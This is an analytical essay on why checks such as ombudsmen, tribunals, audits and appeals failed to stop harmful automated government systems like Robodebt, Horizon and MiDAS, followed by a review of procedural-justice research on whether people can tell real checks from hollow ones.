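Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, faced nearly every kind of check described so far. People could complain to an ombudsman or appeal to an independent tribunal. Journalists and charities publicised incorrect debts, and a Senate committee criticised the scheme. It still ran for more than four years. Experiments on auditors and judges can't explain why, because an operator in an experiment can't ignore a ruling, mislead an investigator or settle a case it expects to lose.

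### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt, which began in July 2015, compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency, the Department of Human Services, with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but an employer's figure often covered a whole year, and the system divided it evenly among the fortnights. If the result was higher than the person had reported, they had to disprove it or repay the supposed overpayment, often with a 10% penalty.

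Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives her an income of A$500 in each. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 each time, or A$2,600 in all. With the 10 percent penalty, the agency demands A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

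Every figure in the Robodebt calculation was right. An auditor who examined only the tax office would have found accurate records, because the fault arose when another agency used them for a different purpose. *Data Patching* (Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes a similar problem, drawing on interviews with 41 people in Bangladesh whose valid records lost their value at a second institution. Separate audits could find that both institutions had followed their own rules. The interviews don't show how often this happens, but the harm can be serious, as it was with Robodebt.

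Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. From September 2016, the system sent 20,000 letters a week, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) and stated that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

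### An investigation that protected the scheme

In late 2014, before Robodebt started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official at the welfare agency had intentionally misled the department while the two were preparing the proposal.

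Outsiders noticed the problem soon after letters went out in large numbers. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining why averaging produced wrong debts. By January, newspapers were reporting many examples. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the agency, warned senior managers. InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023) reports that a sharp rise in complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to investigate.

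The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised many technical problems but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited it against journalists, academics, charities and the Senate committee. The Royal Commission found that the investigation "did more harm than good" and gave Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Sceptics of outside checks warn that they can legitimise harmful systems in this way.

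The failure was partly due to deception. The policy department first gave the Ombudsman only a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When his office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely said that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four of the six people it investigated and found too little admissible evidence to refer the other two for prosecution.

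The Ombudsman's office did eventually have the 2014 warning, and the Royal Commission thought the explanation that came with it made no sense. The office drafted a passage on whether averaging was legal but left it out of the report, and it took none of the available steps to have the legal question settled. It concluded that debts were accurate "based on the available information", but a reviewer who checks only whether a program follows its written rules will approve a program whose rules are wrong. Comparing a hundred randomly chosen debts with people's payslips would have been a much better test.

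### Rulings that the agency ignored

Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, ruled against the agency, holding that an average could not by itself prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The agency corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official who ran the agency's internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling against the scheme.

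The agency could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, but a ruling there would have become public. The tribunal didn't publish first-level rulings, so claimants who won had no easy way to tell others how. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that this shielded the government from bad publicity about the number of such decisions. Claimants had a right to contest their own debts, but even repeated victories didn't change the policy.

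Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The agency reduced Masterton's debt to zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. But her case led officials to ask for advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. In November, the government settled Amato's case, accepted a court declaration to that effect, and stopped raising debts solely from averages.

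By 27 January 2017, Robodebt's online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people. This figure excludes the earlier pilots and manual reviews, but the final total was about 433,000 people. Most of them therefore probably received their debts after the fault was public knowledge, which suggests that the delay in stopping the scheme once it was exposed did more damage than the delay in discovering the fault.

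Class actions did less to expose Robodebt than Cohen and Suzor suggest, since the main one began on the day the government announced the change. It did get people compensation. The government refunded what it had collected and paid a further A$112 million under a settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission, which a new government set up in 2022, used its legal powers to obtain over 958,000 documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. The claimants used this evidence of what officials had known to negotiate another A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation.

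### Horizon and the courts

Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, began recording transactions at British post offices in 1999. Errors in the software made it look as if money was missing from some branches. The Post Office required the self-employed managers of those branches to make up the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation and said that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened.

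Criminal trials failed here despite their high standard of proof, partly because Parliament had repealed a rule that anyone relying on a computer record must show that the computer was working properly. Courts then presumed that it was, unless the defendant produced evidence that it wasn't. Managers could see only their own branch's transactions, while Fujitsu kept the records of known errors. Many managers pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge and possibly prison. The others had to explain a loss that might exist only in the software. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had effectively reversed the burden of proof.

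Much better evidence had been available in an early civil case. In 2003 Jason Coyne, an expert instructed by both sides, concluded that the equipment at Julie Wolstenholme's branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, was defective. The Post Office settled with her on confidential terms. Coyne was also the expert for 555 managers and others who sued the Post Office more than a decade later. This time the claimants had a litigation funder, and Coyne could examine Fujitsu's internal records of faults. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Both cases were adversarial, but the later claimants had far more information, could pay to use it and held out for a judgment.

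The Post Office paid £57.75 million to settle the group's claims, but about £46 million of that went on legal and funding costs. Few individuals could have brought such a case, and Post Office helpline staff had told many managers that nobody else was having problems. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven managers' stories in 2009, and Alan Bates, a former manager, founded an alliance that brought many more together.

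Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office also commissioned an independent review in 2012 from the forensic accountants Second Sight. In their interim report the next year, the accountants described faults in Horizon but said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office repeated that statement in its defence, much as Australian ministers used the Ombudsman's report. When the accountants became more critical, the Post Office ended their contract. This fits what critics of the auditee-pays model expect.

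Second Sight's work still revealed that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known of errors that he hadn't mentioned in court. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that the witness had lost his credibility. Prosecutions based on Horizon mostly stopped after that, but the Post Office didn't give Clarke's advice to the people it had already convicted. Their convictions stood for years, until the group's lawsuit and the appeals that followed made the evidence public.

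### Fraud accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan had made much the same mistake almost two years before Australia did. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to find fraud. MiDAS could spread the earnings an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so honest claimants could seem to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer opened, and if a claimant didn't answer within ten days, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, and the state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

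The agency later reviewed 22,427 accusations that the software had made alone and withdrew 93% of them. About 44% of the accusations involving staff were also wrong. Staff involvement clearly didn't make the process safe, but comparing the two rates doesn't show exactly how much it helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. In total, Michigan wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people.

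The fully automated accusations ended in August 2015, after 22 months, which was fast compared with the other scandals. A law school clinic had seen the same errors in case after case, and in April 2015 a nonprofit law centre and the car workers' union sued the agency in federal court on behalf of a larger group. Federal officials and journalists were also pressing the agency by August, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason it changed its practice. The state's auditor general published critical reports only in 2016. The Michigan Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that victims could seek damages, and the state then agreed to pay US$20 million.

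The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had more to do with people than with software. From 2013 the tax administration used a model that learned from past cases to select applications for checking, and one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Staff examined the selected files, and if they found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they often reclaimed a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The administration has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many were caught in separate fraud investigations that targeted entire childcare agencies, so the model's share of the harm is unknown.

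The parents had a right of appeal, but the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. It later acknowledged that it had kept to this strict interpretation for too long. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised her superiors that it had treated parents unlawfully and should compensate them. That August, the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families. Palmen's superiors acted on neither recommendation until persistent pressure from the newspaper *Trouw*, the broadcaster RTL and two members of parliament forced them to. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that government, parliament and the courts had all failed, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

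### Student grants and visas

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. From 2012 the education agency, DUO, used a simple scoring rule to choose which recipients of this grant to investigate for living at home. Students scored higher if they were younger, attended vocational college or lived close to their parents. The rule didn't use ethnicity, but investigators visited students with a migration background far more often than others.

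Journalists exposed this in June 2023, after asking lawyers about the students they had defended. The minister suspended the rule almost immediately and ordered an investigation by the accounting firm PwC. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, also examined the rule for DUO. DUO doesn't record students' origins, so the auditors got group totals for more than 300,000 students from the national statistics office. By March 2024 the government had accepted that the checks were indirectly discriminatory, and in November it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

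The official apology came less than a year after the first newspaper article, whereas the denials over childcare benefits had lasted years. The earlier scandal probably made ministers more willing to listen. The audits turned lawyers' impressions into figures that DUO couldn't dismiss, but they did not discover the problem. The rule had been in use for eleven years, and anyone with the same data could have made the same comparison much sooner.

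Canada requires an assessment before a system goes into use. Its immigration department uses software that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically approves some applicants' eligibility. An officer still makes the final decision on each application, and only officers can refuse one. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the department's published impact assessment and a review of the system by Canada's National Research Council.

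The assessment contains 65 questions about risk, but only nine are long-answer questions. It rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". It describes tests for bias, audit trails and records of when officers override the system, but repeatedly notes that many of these documents are not public. The research council praised the model, a decision tree that an expert can follow branch by branch, for its transparency. It also recommended trying more complex models, but the department refused because they would be harder to explain. Here the department cared more about explanation than the council did, perhaps because the council focused mainly on the quality of the modelling.

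An applicant who found both documents would learn that software sorts the applications and can't refuse her, but she would learn little about which facts it uses, how it defines a complex case or how much longer such a case will take. An officer couldn't tell her either, because the department keeps the sorting rules from officers so that the software won't influence them.

Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 posts from Canadian immigration forums on Reddit. One poster said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa because of insufficient funds, and asked whether the C$1,500 the friend had reported was too little for a four-hour stopover. Others compared waiting times or asked whether an American visa would speed up processing. Waits affected weddings, job offers and one woman's hope of having her parents with her when she gave birth.

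These posts show how little applicants understand the process, but they don't show that the software caused any harm. Only about 5% of the posts, roughly 160, were clearly about visitor visas, and the people who wrote them couldn't know how the system had sorted their applications. Officers, not the software, made the refusals. The limits on what the system may do probably protect applicants more than the published paperwork does. If the system wrongly approves someone's eligibility, the applicant benefits and an officer can still correct the mistake, whereas Robodebt's mistakes became debts unless the victim could disprove them.

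### The cases side by side

| System | What went wrong | People harmed | Checks in place | Who exposed the fault | What stopped it | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged income created false debts | About 433,000 | Tribunal, Ombudsman, Senate, courts | Charities, the press and tribunal members | Two court cases and the legal advice they prompted | 4 years 4 months |
| Horizon | Software errors looked like missing money | Over 900 convicted, about 10,000 eligible for compensation | Criminal and civil courts | Branch managers, a court expert, a trade magazine | Legal advice in 2013 ended most prosecutions, and a 2019 judgment opened the way to appeals | About 14 years of prosecutions |
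| Michigan's MiDAS | Averaged earnings and silence counted as fraud | About 40,000 | Appeals, federal oversight, state auditor | A law clinic, lawyers and the press | Federal lawsuit and public pressure | 22 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Discriminatory selection, then excessive recovery | Over 40,000 parents | Courts, Ombudsman, parliament | Parents' lawyers, the Ombudsman, the press | Press and parliament, then a change in case law | About 7 years for the model |
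| Dutch student grants | Indirect discrimination in choosing whom to investigate | Over 10,000 repaid | Courts, data protection authority | Lawyers and journalists, with audits as confirmation | The minister | 11 years |
| Canada's visa triage | No fault established | Unknown | Impact assessment, peer review, officers' decisions | Nobody so far | Still in use | Since 2018 |

In every case with a proven fault, lawyers, journalists or victims' groups had raised the alarm before a formal audit confirmed it. This supports the argument for many independent sources of information. It is weaker evidence against audits, because nobody seems to have audited these systems thoroughly while they were new. The Ombudsman's and Second Sight's investigations came closest, and both show how an operator can exploit a cautious report.

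In all four large scandals, the burden of proof also fell on the accused. Welfare recipients had to disprove an income figure based on an average, branch managers had to explain a false shortfall, Michigan's claimants had to answer a questionnaire they might never see, and Dutch parents had to document every payment. This fits the theoretical model in which a judge makes many more mistakes if she presumes that a well-informed operator is right. The pattern doesn't prove that the burden of proof caused the scandals, since many tax offices make similar demands without ruining thousands of people.

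### Information, power and will

Someone in government or working for the operator usually had the proof that outsiders often lacked. In the Australian, British and Dutch scandals, lawyers had described the central problem in writing, but their superiors or clients kept the advice from the people it would have helped. A duty to disclose legal advice to investigators, or stronger protection for employees who reveal it, might have ended the harm years earlier. Better technical tests would not have stopped superiors and clients from withholding the advice.

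A more general problem was that the checks lacked power. The Australian tribunal could cancel one debt but not the averaging rule, and both countries' ombudsmen could only recommend changes. Robodebt ended when a court was about to decide the legal question for everybody. Operators seem to understand that such a ruling threatens their system, because the Post Office settled with Wolstenholme and the Australian agency cancelled Masterton's debt. An operator that can choose which cases reach judgment can lose many small disputes without having to change its system.

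But some bodies had enough power and didn't use it. The Dutch Council of State could have rejected the all-or-nothing rule years before it did. Australia's Ombudsman could have tried to get the tribunal to rule on whether averaging was lawful. English judges could have made the Post Office disclose more about Horizon's errors. They may all have assumed that a public institution with professional staff was probably telling the truth. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it makes the exceptions hard to catch.

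Most of the reforms after Robodebt deal with information. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a legal duty for officials to help the Ombudsman, publication of important first-level tribunal rulings, and public access to the rules inside automated systems. It also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the recommendations in full or in principle, but not the call to end the special secrecy of Cabinet documents. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1* describes a bill to strengthen the oversight agencies' powers.

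More information may not be enough if agencies still feel free to disregard rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies that accounted for about 96% of the tribunal's new cases, and found that most had no agency-wide approach to learning from the results. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated some older debts based on people's earnings. Two months later the department said it would keep using its own interpretation of the law. The dispute concerned a different method from Robodebt's averaging, and the department may have had good legal arguments, but an appeal would have been the orderly way to test them.

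### What a fair sample would look like

Scandals are a poor guide to how often checks work. Imagine that 100 of a government's automated systems have serious faults. If checks catch 80 of those faults early, the operators fix them and few people hear about it. Half of the other 20 become scandals. A researcher who studies those ten scandals will find that the checks failed every time. She would find the same if the checks had caught only 20 faults and 40 of the rest had become scandals. She therefore can't tell from the scandals she studies whether checks catch 80% of serious faults or 20%.

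Case histories are better for showing how a check fails and for comparing different checks of the same system. For example, Australian tribunal members and the Ombudsman looked at the same averaging rule in 2017, and some of the tribunal members got the law right. Even this comparison favours checks that tend to succeed late, because the table would not include a system that an early check had stopped.

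The Netherlands Court of Audit came closer to a fair sample in 2022, when it examined nine algorithms used by different public bodies. Six failed at least one of its basic requirements. The auditors chose the nine deliberately, partly for their effect on citizens, so we can't infer from the result what share of all government algorithms is sound. An algorithm can also fail a requirement, such as keeping proper records, without harming anyone.

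A better study would start with a random sample from a complete list of automated systems, weighted toward those that affect many people. Investigators would take a random sample of each system's decisions and determine what each decision should have been. For the systems that turned out to be harmful, they would then review earlier audits, appeals, complaints and press reports, and check whether the operator had acted on them. They would also need records of systems that operators had repaired or abandoned before launch, or they would miss cases where checks had prevented harm.

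The study would have to be large. If one system in ten has a serious fault, a random sample of 200 will include about 20 faulty ones. If earlier checks had caught half of those, the checks' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points would take nearly 1,000 systems, or fewer if investigators concentrated on types of system that often go wrong.

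Compiling a register of automated systems may be harder than doing the statistics. Australian officials insisted that Robodebt hadn't changed how they assessed income, so they might never have registered it as a new automated system. Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to condense visa files so that officers can decide faster. Lawyers blame it for generic refusals, but the department says it is based on Excel and isn't AI. A register that left out spreadsheets would also leave out systems like those in Australia and Michigan, which caused harm through simple arithmetic.

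## Do checks make people accept automated decisions, and should they?

Australian ministers answered critics of Robodebt by citing the Ombudsman's flawed report. That tactic makes sense only if people trust a system more once someone has checked it. Psychologists began studying this kind of effect in the 1970s by asking what makes people accept a judgment that goes against them.

### Control over one's own case

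*Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, describes experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial ways of settling disputes. The two differ in who gathers and presents the evidence, a power Thibaut and Walker called process control. In one experiment, students competed in a business game and then went through a staged trial over an accusation of spying. The experimenters set both the procedure and the verdict, so they could compare students who got the same verdict under different procedures. Students thought the adversarial procedure was fairer, whether they won or lost.

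Crombag (2003) reports in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* that people in these experiments preferred adversarial procedures whatever system their own country used. But Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, cites a later comparison in which Americans preferred adversarial procedure and Dutch people inquisitorial, so familiarity may explain part of the preference.

Sevier also ran three experiments with Americans recruited online. In one, 198 people read about a woman who sued a drug company because its antibiotic had made her ill. Half read about an adversarial procedure, in which the two sides called and cross-examined the witnesses, and half about an inquisitorial one, in which the judge did nearly all the questioning. On a seven-point scale, people rated the adversarial procedure higher for justice (5.08 against 3.67) and the inquisitorial one higher for finding the truth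 (5.13 against 4.62). They rated the two about equally legitimate (4.97 and 4.98).

The kind of dispute also mattered. Sevier asked 339 people to choose a procedure for the trial of a driver accused of injuring a child. When the driver denied having been at the wheel, 55% chose the inquisitorial procedure, but when he admitted driving and denied carelessness, 67% chose the adversarial one. A claimant might therefore be content to let an official find out whether the wages in her file belong to someone else, but want to argue her own case about whether she had a good excuse for reporting wages late. But Sevier's participants had nothing at stake, and real claimants may feel differently.

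### Winning and being heard

People also think better of a decision when they win, which makes it easy to overestimate the effect of a check. Suppose an agency rejects 1,000 claims, and 30% of the claimants accept the result as fair. The agency then introduces an appeal that reverses 200 of the rejections. If 80% of the people who win on appeal accept the result, and 30% of those still rejected do, acceptance rises from 300 people to 400. The appeal has corrected 200 decisions, but the people who still lost are no more likely to accept the result than before.

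To isolate the effect of the procedure, researchers must compare people with the same outcome, as Thibaut and Walker did. Earlier research found that fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad result, according to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). A government that surveyed everyone who used its software could miss this effect if most of them got what they wanted.

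Psychologists disagree about why procedure matters to people. Thibaut and Walker emphasised that control over the process gives people influence over the result. Later researchers, including Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, argued that a respectful hearing also shows people that they are valued members of the group. If people want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when mistakes are common. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction on hiring software.

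### What job seekers want from hiring software

In the experiment, 1,919 American job seekers each chose between two hiring systems eight times. The researchers randomly varied six features of the systems, including the share of qualified applicants each system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
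| A human makes the decision, with AI suggestions or after AI screening | 27.2 points |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| The system has an independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

All the checks made a system more attractive, but the audit had the smallest effect. An audit may protect applicants as a group, but it gives a rejected applicant nothing to use in her own case.

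The value job seekers placed on an appeal hardly changed with the error rate. If appeals corrected half of wrongful rejections, they would help 50 of every 1,000 qualified applicants at a 10% error rate and 150 at 30%. Job seekers who cared only about correcting errors should therefore have valued the appeal much more at the higher rate. The change was within three points, and Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change of less than five points as negligible.

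They consider this consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, but other explanations are possible. Applicants may doubt that a company whose software makes many mistakes would run a good appeal, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the software is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. The choices were also hypothetical, and every check was free. A real appeal takes time, and some people who value the option to appeal would never use it.

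### What the public asks for

The job seekers were lukewarm about audits, but polls show much stronger support for testing. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The survey's first edition (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) also found support for required safety tests among 1,601 adults. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that likely voters nationwide preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one.

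People want these tests partly because they distrust the companies. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 American adults in September 2026 found that a large majority favoured independent safety benchmarks even if these slowed development, and that 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). But they don't have much confidence in the government either. Two-thirds of the 2,064 adults in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) thought government policy probably or certainly wouldn't ensure appropriate use of AI. In a June poll, Verasight (2026) found that 81% would let the federal government block a risky system, but only 30% trusted it more than AI developers to judge whether a model was safe.

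These polls measure demand for checks, which is different from accepting a decision that someone has checked. A person can support testing because she expects the results to be bad. Most of the questions also concern powerful AI models, so the answers are weak evidence of how a benefit claimant would react to a suspension letter from an audited agency. Pollsters rarely make people choose between safety tests and something else they want. In the Quinnipiac poll, for instance, 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the results don't show which they would put first.

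### Can people recognise a hollow check?

An operator could exploit the demand for checks by offering an appeal that never changes a decision or an audit that examines only paperwork. If people trusted these as much as real checks, we could not judge a check's quality from its approval ratings.

Several findings suggest that appearances do affect how fair people think a procedure is. Sevier notes that people value the chance to speak even when told it won't affect the outcome. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students worked toward a target set by the experimenter. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards and some not at all. Those who commented afterwards, too late to change the target, thought the procedure fairer than those who couldn't comment, but less fair than those who commented beforehand.

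Job seekers were less discerning in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In some systems, AI made suggestions and a human decided. In others, AI screened the applications first and the human chose among those that passed. Compared with a system in which AI decided alone, job seekers were 28.7 points more likely to choose the first arrangement and 25.7 points more likely to choose the second, even though the human in the second never saw applicants whom the software had wrongly rejected. The difference between the two didn't grow when the software made more mistakes.

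People noticed more when they could read the reasons for a decision. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans official letters about a daycare place, a university application and an asylum seeker's request to move. Some letters gave no reason, and others said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations. The rest stated the general criteria, and some of these also explained the individual result. Participants rated fairness on a seven-point scale.

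| Reason in the letter | Gain in fairness, automated decision | Gain in fairness, human decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed the regulations | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| The general criteria | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the result | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| The criteria, and what caused the result | 1.22 | 0.82 |

For automated decisions, the empty reason raised ratings about a quarter as much as the best one. Without any reasons, people rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points below human ones, but individual reasons reduced the gap to about 0.2. But when a human decided the university application, the empty reason did about as well as the individual ones.

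The participants could tell when a reason was empty, but they could not check whether a detailed one was true. A letter saying that no daycare place was available would have read the same even if ten places had been open. Robodebt's letters could give an exact income figure that was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer specific reasons to vague ones, but an operator can satisfy that preference with specific reasons that are false.

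*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews conflicting studies of how people respond to explanations of AI systems. In some, meaningless explanations raised trust as much as real ones, while in others people felt more confident after a meaningful explanation. In the paper's own research on chess puzzles, people did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after meaningless ones. Testing what people can do with an explanation may therefore reveal more about its quality than asking whether they like it.

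People are also harder to fool when they can see a system's mistakes. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people did not trust a classifier that was right only 3% of the time, whatever explanation came with it. Random explanations lowered their trust in one that was right 76% of the time. A claimant usually sees only one decision, so she has much less evidence for judging the system.

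A person who appeals an automated decision can see who hears the appeal. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reports earlier findings that people think an appeal is less fair if the original decision-maker hears it. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that only one of the features they tested, the reviewer's profile, affected people's views of the reviewer's ability, goodwill and honesty. An operator could satisfy both preferences by appointing a new reviewer with an impressive title, even if that reviewer had no power to change decisions.

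Claimants can better judge whether an appeal process is a sham by comparing results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the process is a sham that rejects everyone, and suppose a real one would reject 60% of appellants. A claimant who loses should put the chance of a sham at only 63%. If she learns that four others have also lost, she should raise it to 93%. Publishing the share of appeals that succeed would give everyone better evidence than comparing a few results.

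A check that is only for show may make people less willing to accept a decision if they discuss it with one another. In 1979 Robert Folger and colleagues found that having a say could make people more dissatisfied with an unfair result if they learned that a peer also thought it unfair. Audits that are only for show are harder to expose in this way because the people affected never see the auditor at work.

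### Trust that a check hasn't earned

For deliberative democrats, legitimacy depends on reasons that people could accept, so trust in a sham appeal wouldn't count as legitimacy, however many people shared it. Claimants trust the sham only because they don't know that the reviewer can't change anything, and an agency could hardly offer that fact as a reason to accept the result. One way to apply this standard is to ask whether people would still trust a check if they knew exactly how it worked. They could still trust an audit of 300 random decisions, but probably not an audit of tick-boxes.

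By the same standard, an unpopular check isn't necessarily worthless. Job seekers gave audits little weight, but an audit can find a bias that no single applicant could detect. People may undervalue audits because they never meet anyone an audit has helped.

Others think acceptance is important in itself. Abiri argues that voluntary compliance, cooperation and lasting policies all depend on people recognising an authority as rightful. Social media platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise, yet many users still questioned the companies' right to set the rules. The companies also faced tighter regulation and the risk of losing their audiences. Henning and Langenbach add that officials who expect distrust may not adopt software that would make better decisions. Another argument is that acceptance helps keep the peace, because someone has to lose a dispute over a daycare place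 and everyone is better off if the losers can accept that and move on.

These are good reasons to make sound checks visible and easy to understand. They are much weaker reasons to defend sham checks, because accepting a wrong decision can be harmful. If a sham appeal persuaded one in ten of the 4,950 honest people flagged by the fraud model that their suspension must be right, 495 people would give up money they were owed. The ombudsman might also lose up to 495 complaints that could have exposed the fault. People would probably accept the decisions only until someone revealed how the appeal worked, and they might then distrust honest tribunals too.

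Compliance is also a poor measure of whether people think automated decisions are legitimate. In Wang and colleagues' survey, respondents rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. People who need a job may apply to a company whose methods they reject, and a benefit claimant can't take her claim to another agency. Few complaints or appeals may therefore mean only that people see no alternative.

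### An experiment on real and hollow checks

Most of these experiments changed how a check looked or what people knew about it. To find out whether people can recognise a good check from experience, researchers would have to vary the check's actual strength while keeping its appearance the same.

They could do this with paid online work. Software would reject some correct answers and refuse payment for them. Workers in two groups would see the same appeal form, wait the same time and get replies of the same length. A reviewer would recheck the work and could restore the payment in one group, but would reject every appeal in the other. Half the workers in each of these groups would also see how often other people's appeals had succeeded. A third group would not be able to appeal.

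Each worker's first dispute should concern an answer that really was wrong, so that both kinds of appeal would uphold the rejection and any difference in trust would have to come from the quality of the reply. Later disputes would include correct answers, to show whether workers learn from results. The researchers should record what workers say and also what they do, such as whether they appeal again or stop working. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points, which was the effect of an empty reason in Henning and Langenbach's study. The researchers would have to tell workers about the sham afterwards and pay them what they were owed.

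Researchers could test audits in a similar way by giving two groups of readers identical certificates. One group's certificate would come from an auditor who reinvestigated randomly chosen decisions, and the other's from an auditor who checked only the paperwork. Half the readers in each group would also get the full report. If trust differed between the groups only among readers who got the report, a law requiring publication of full reports would help people judge audits for themselves.

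Giving real benefit claimants a sham appeal would be wrong, but a tribunal service could improve the review for a random half of cases, for example by giving the reviewer the agency's full file, and send all claimants letters in the same form. If the better reviews corrected more errors but claimants who lost trusted both kinds equally, the service would know not to judge its appeals by satisfaction surveys. If trust rose along with accuracy even among those who lost, the surveys would be useful evidence of quality, though reinvestigating a sample of cases would still be a better test.
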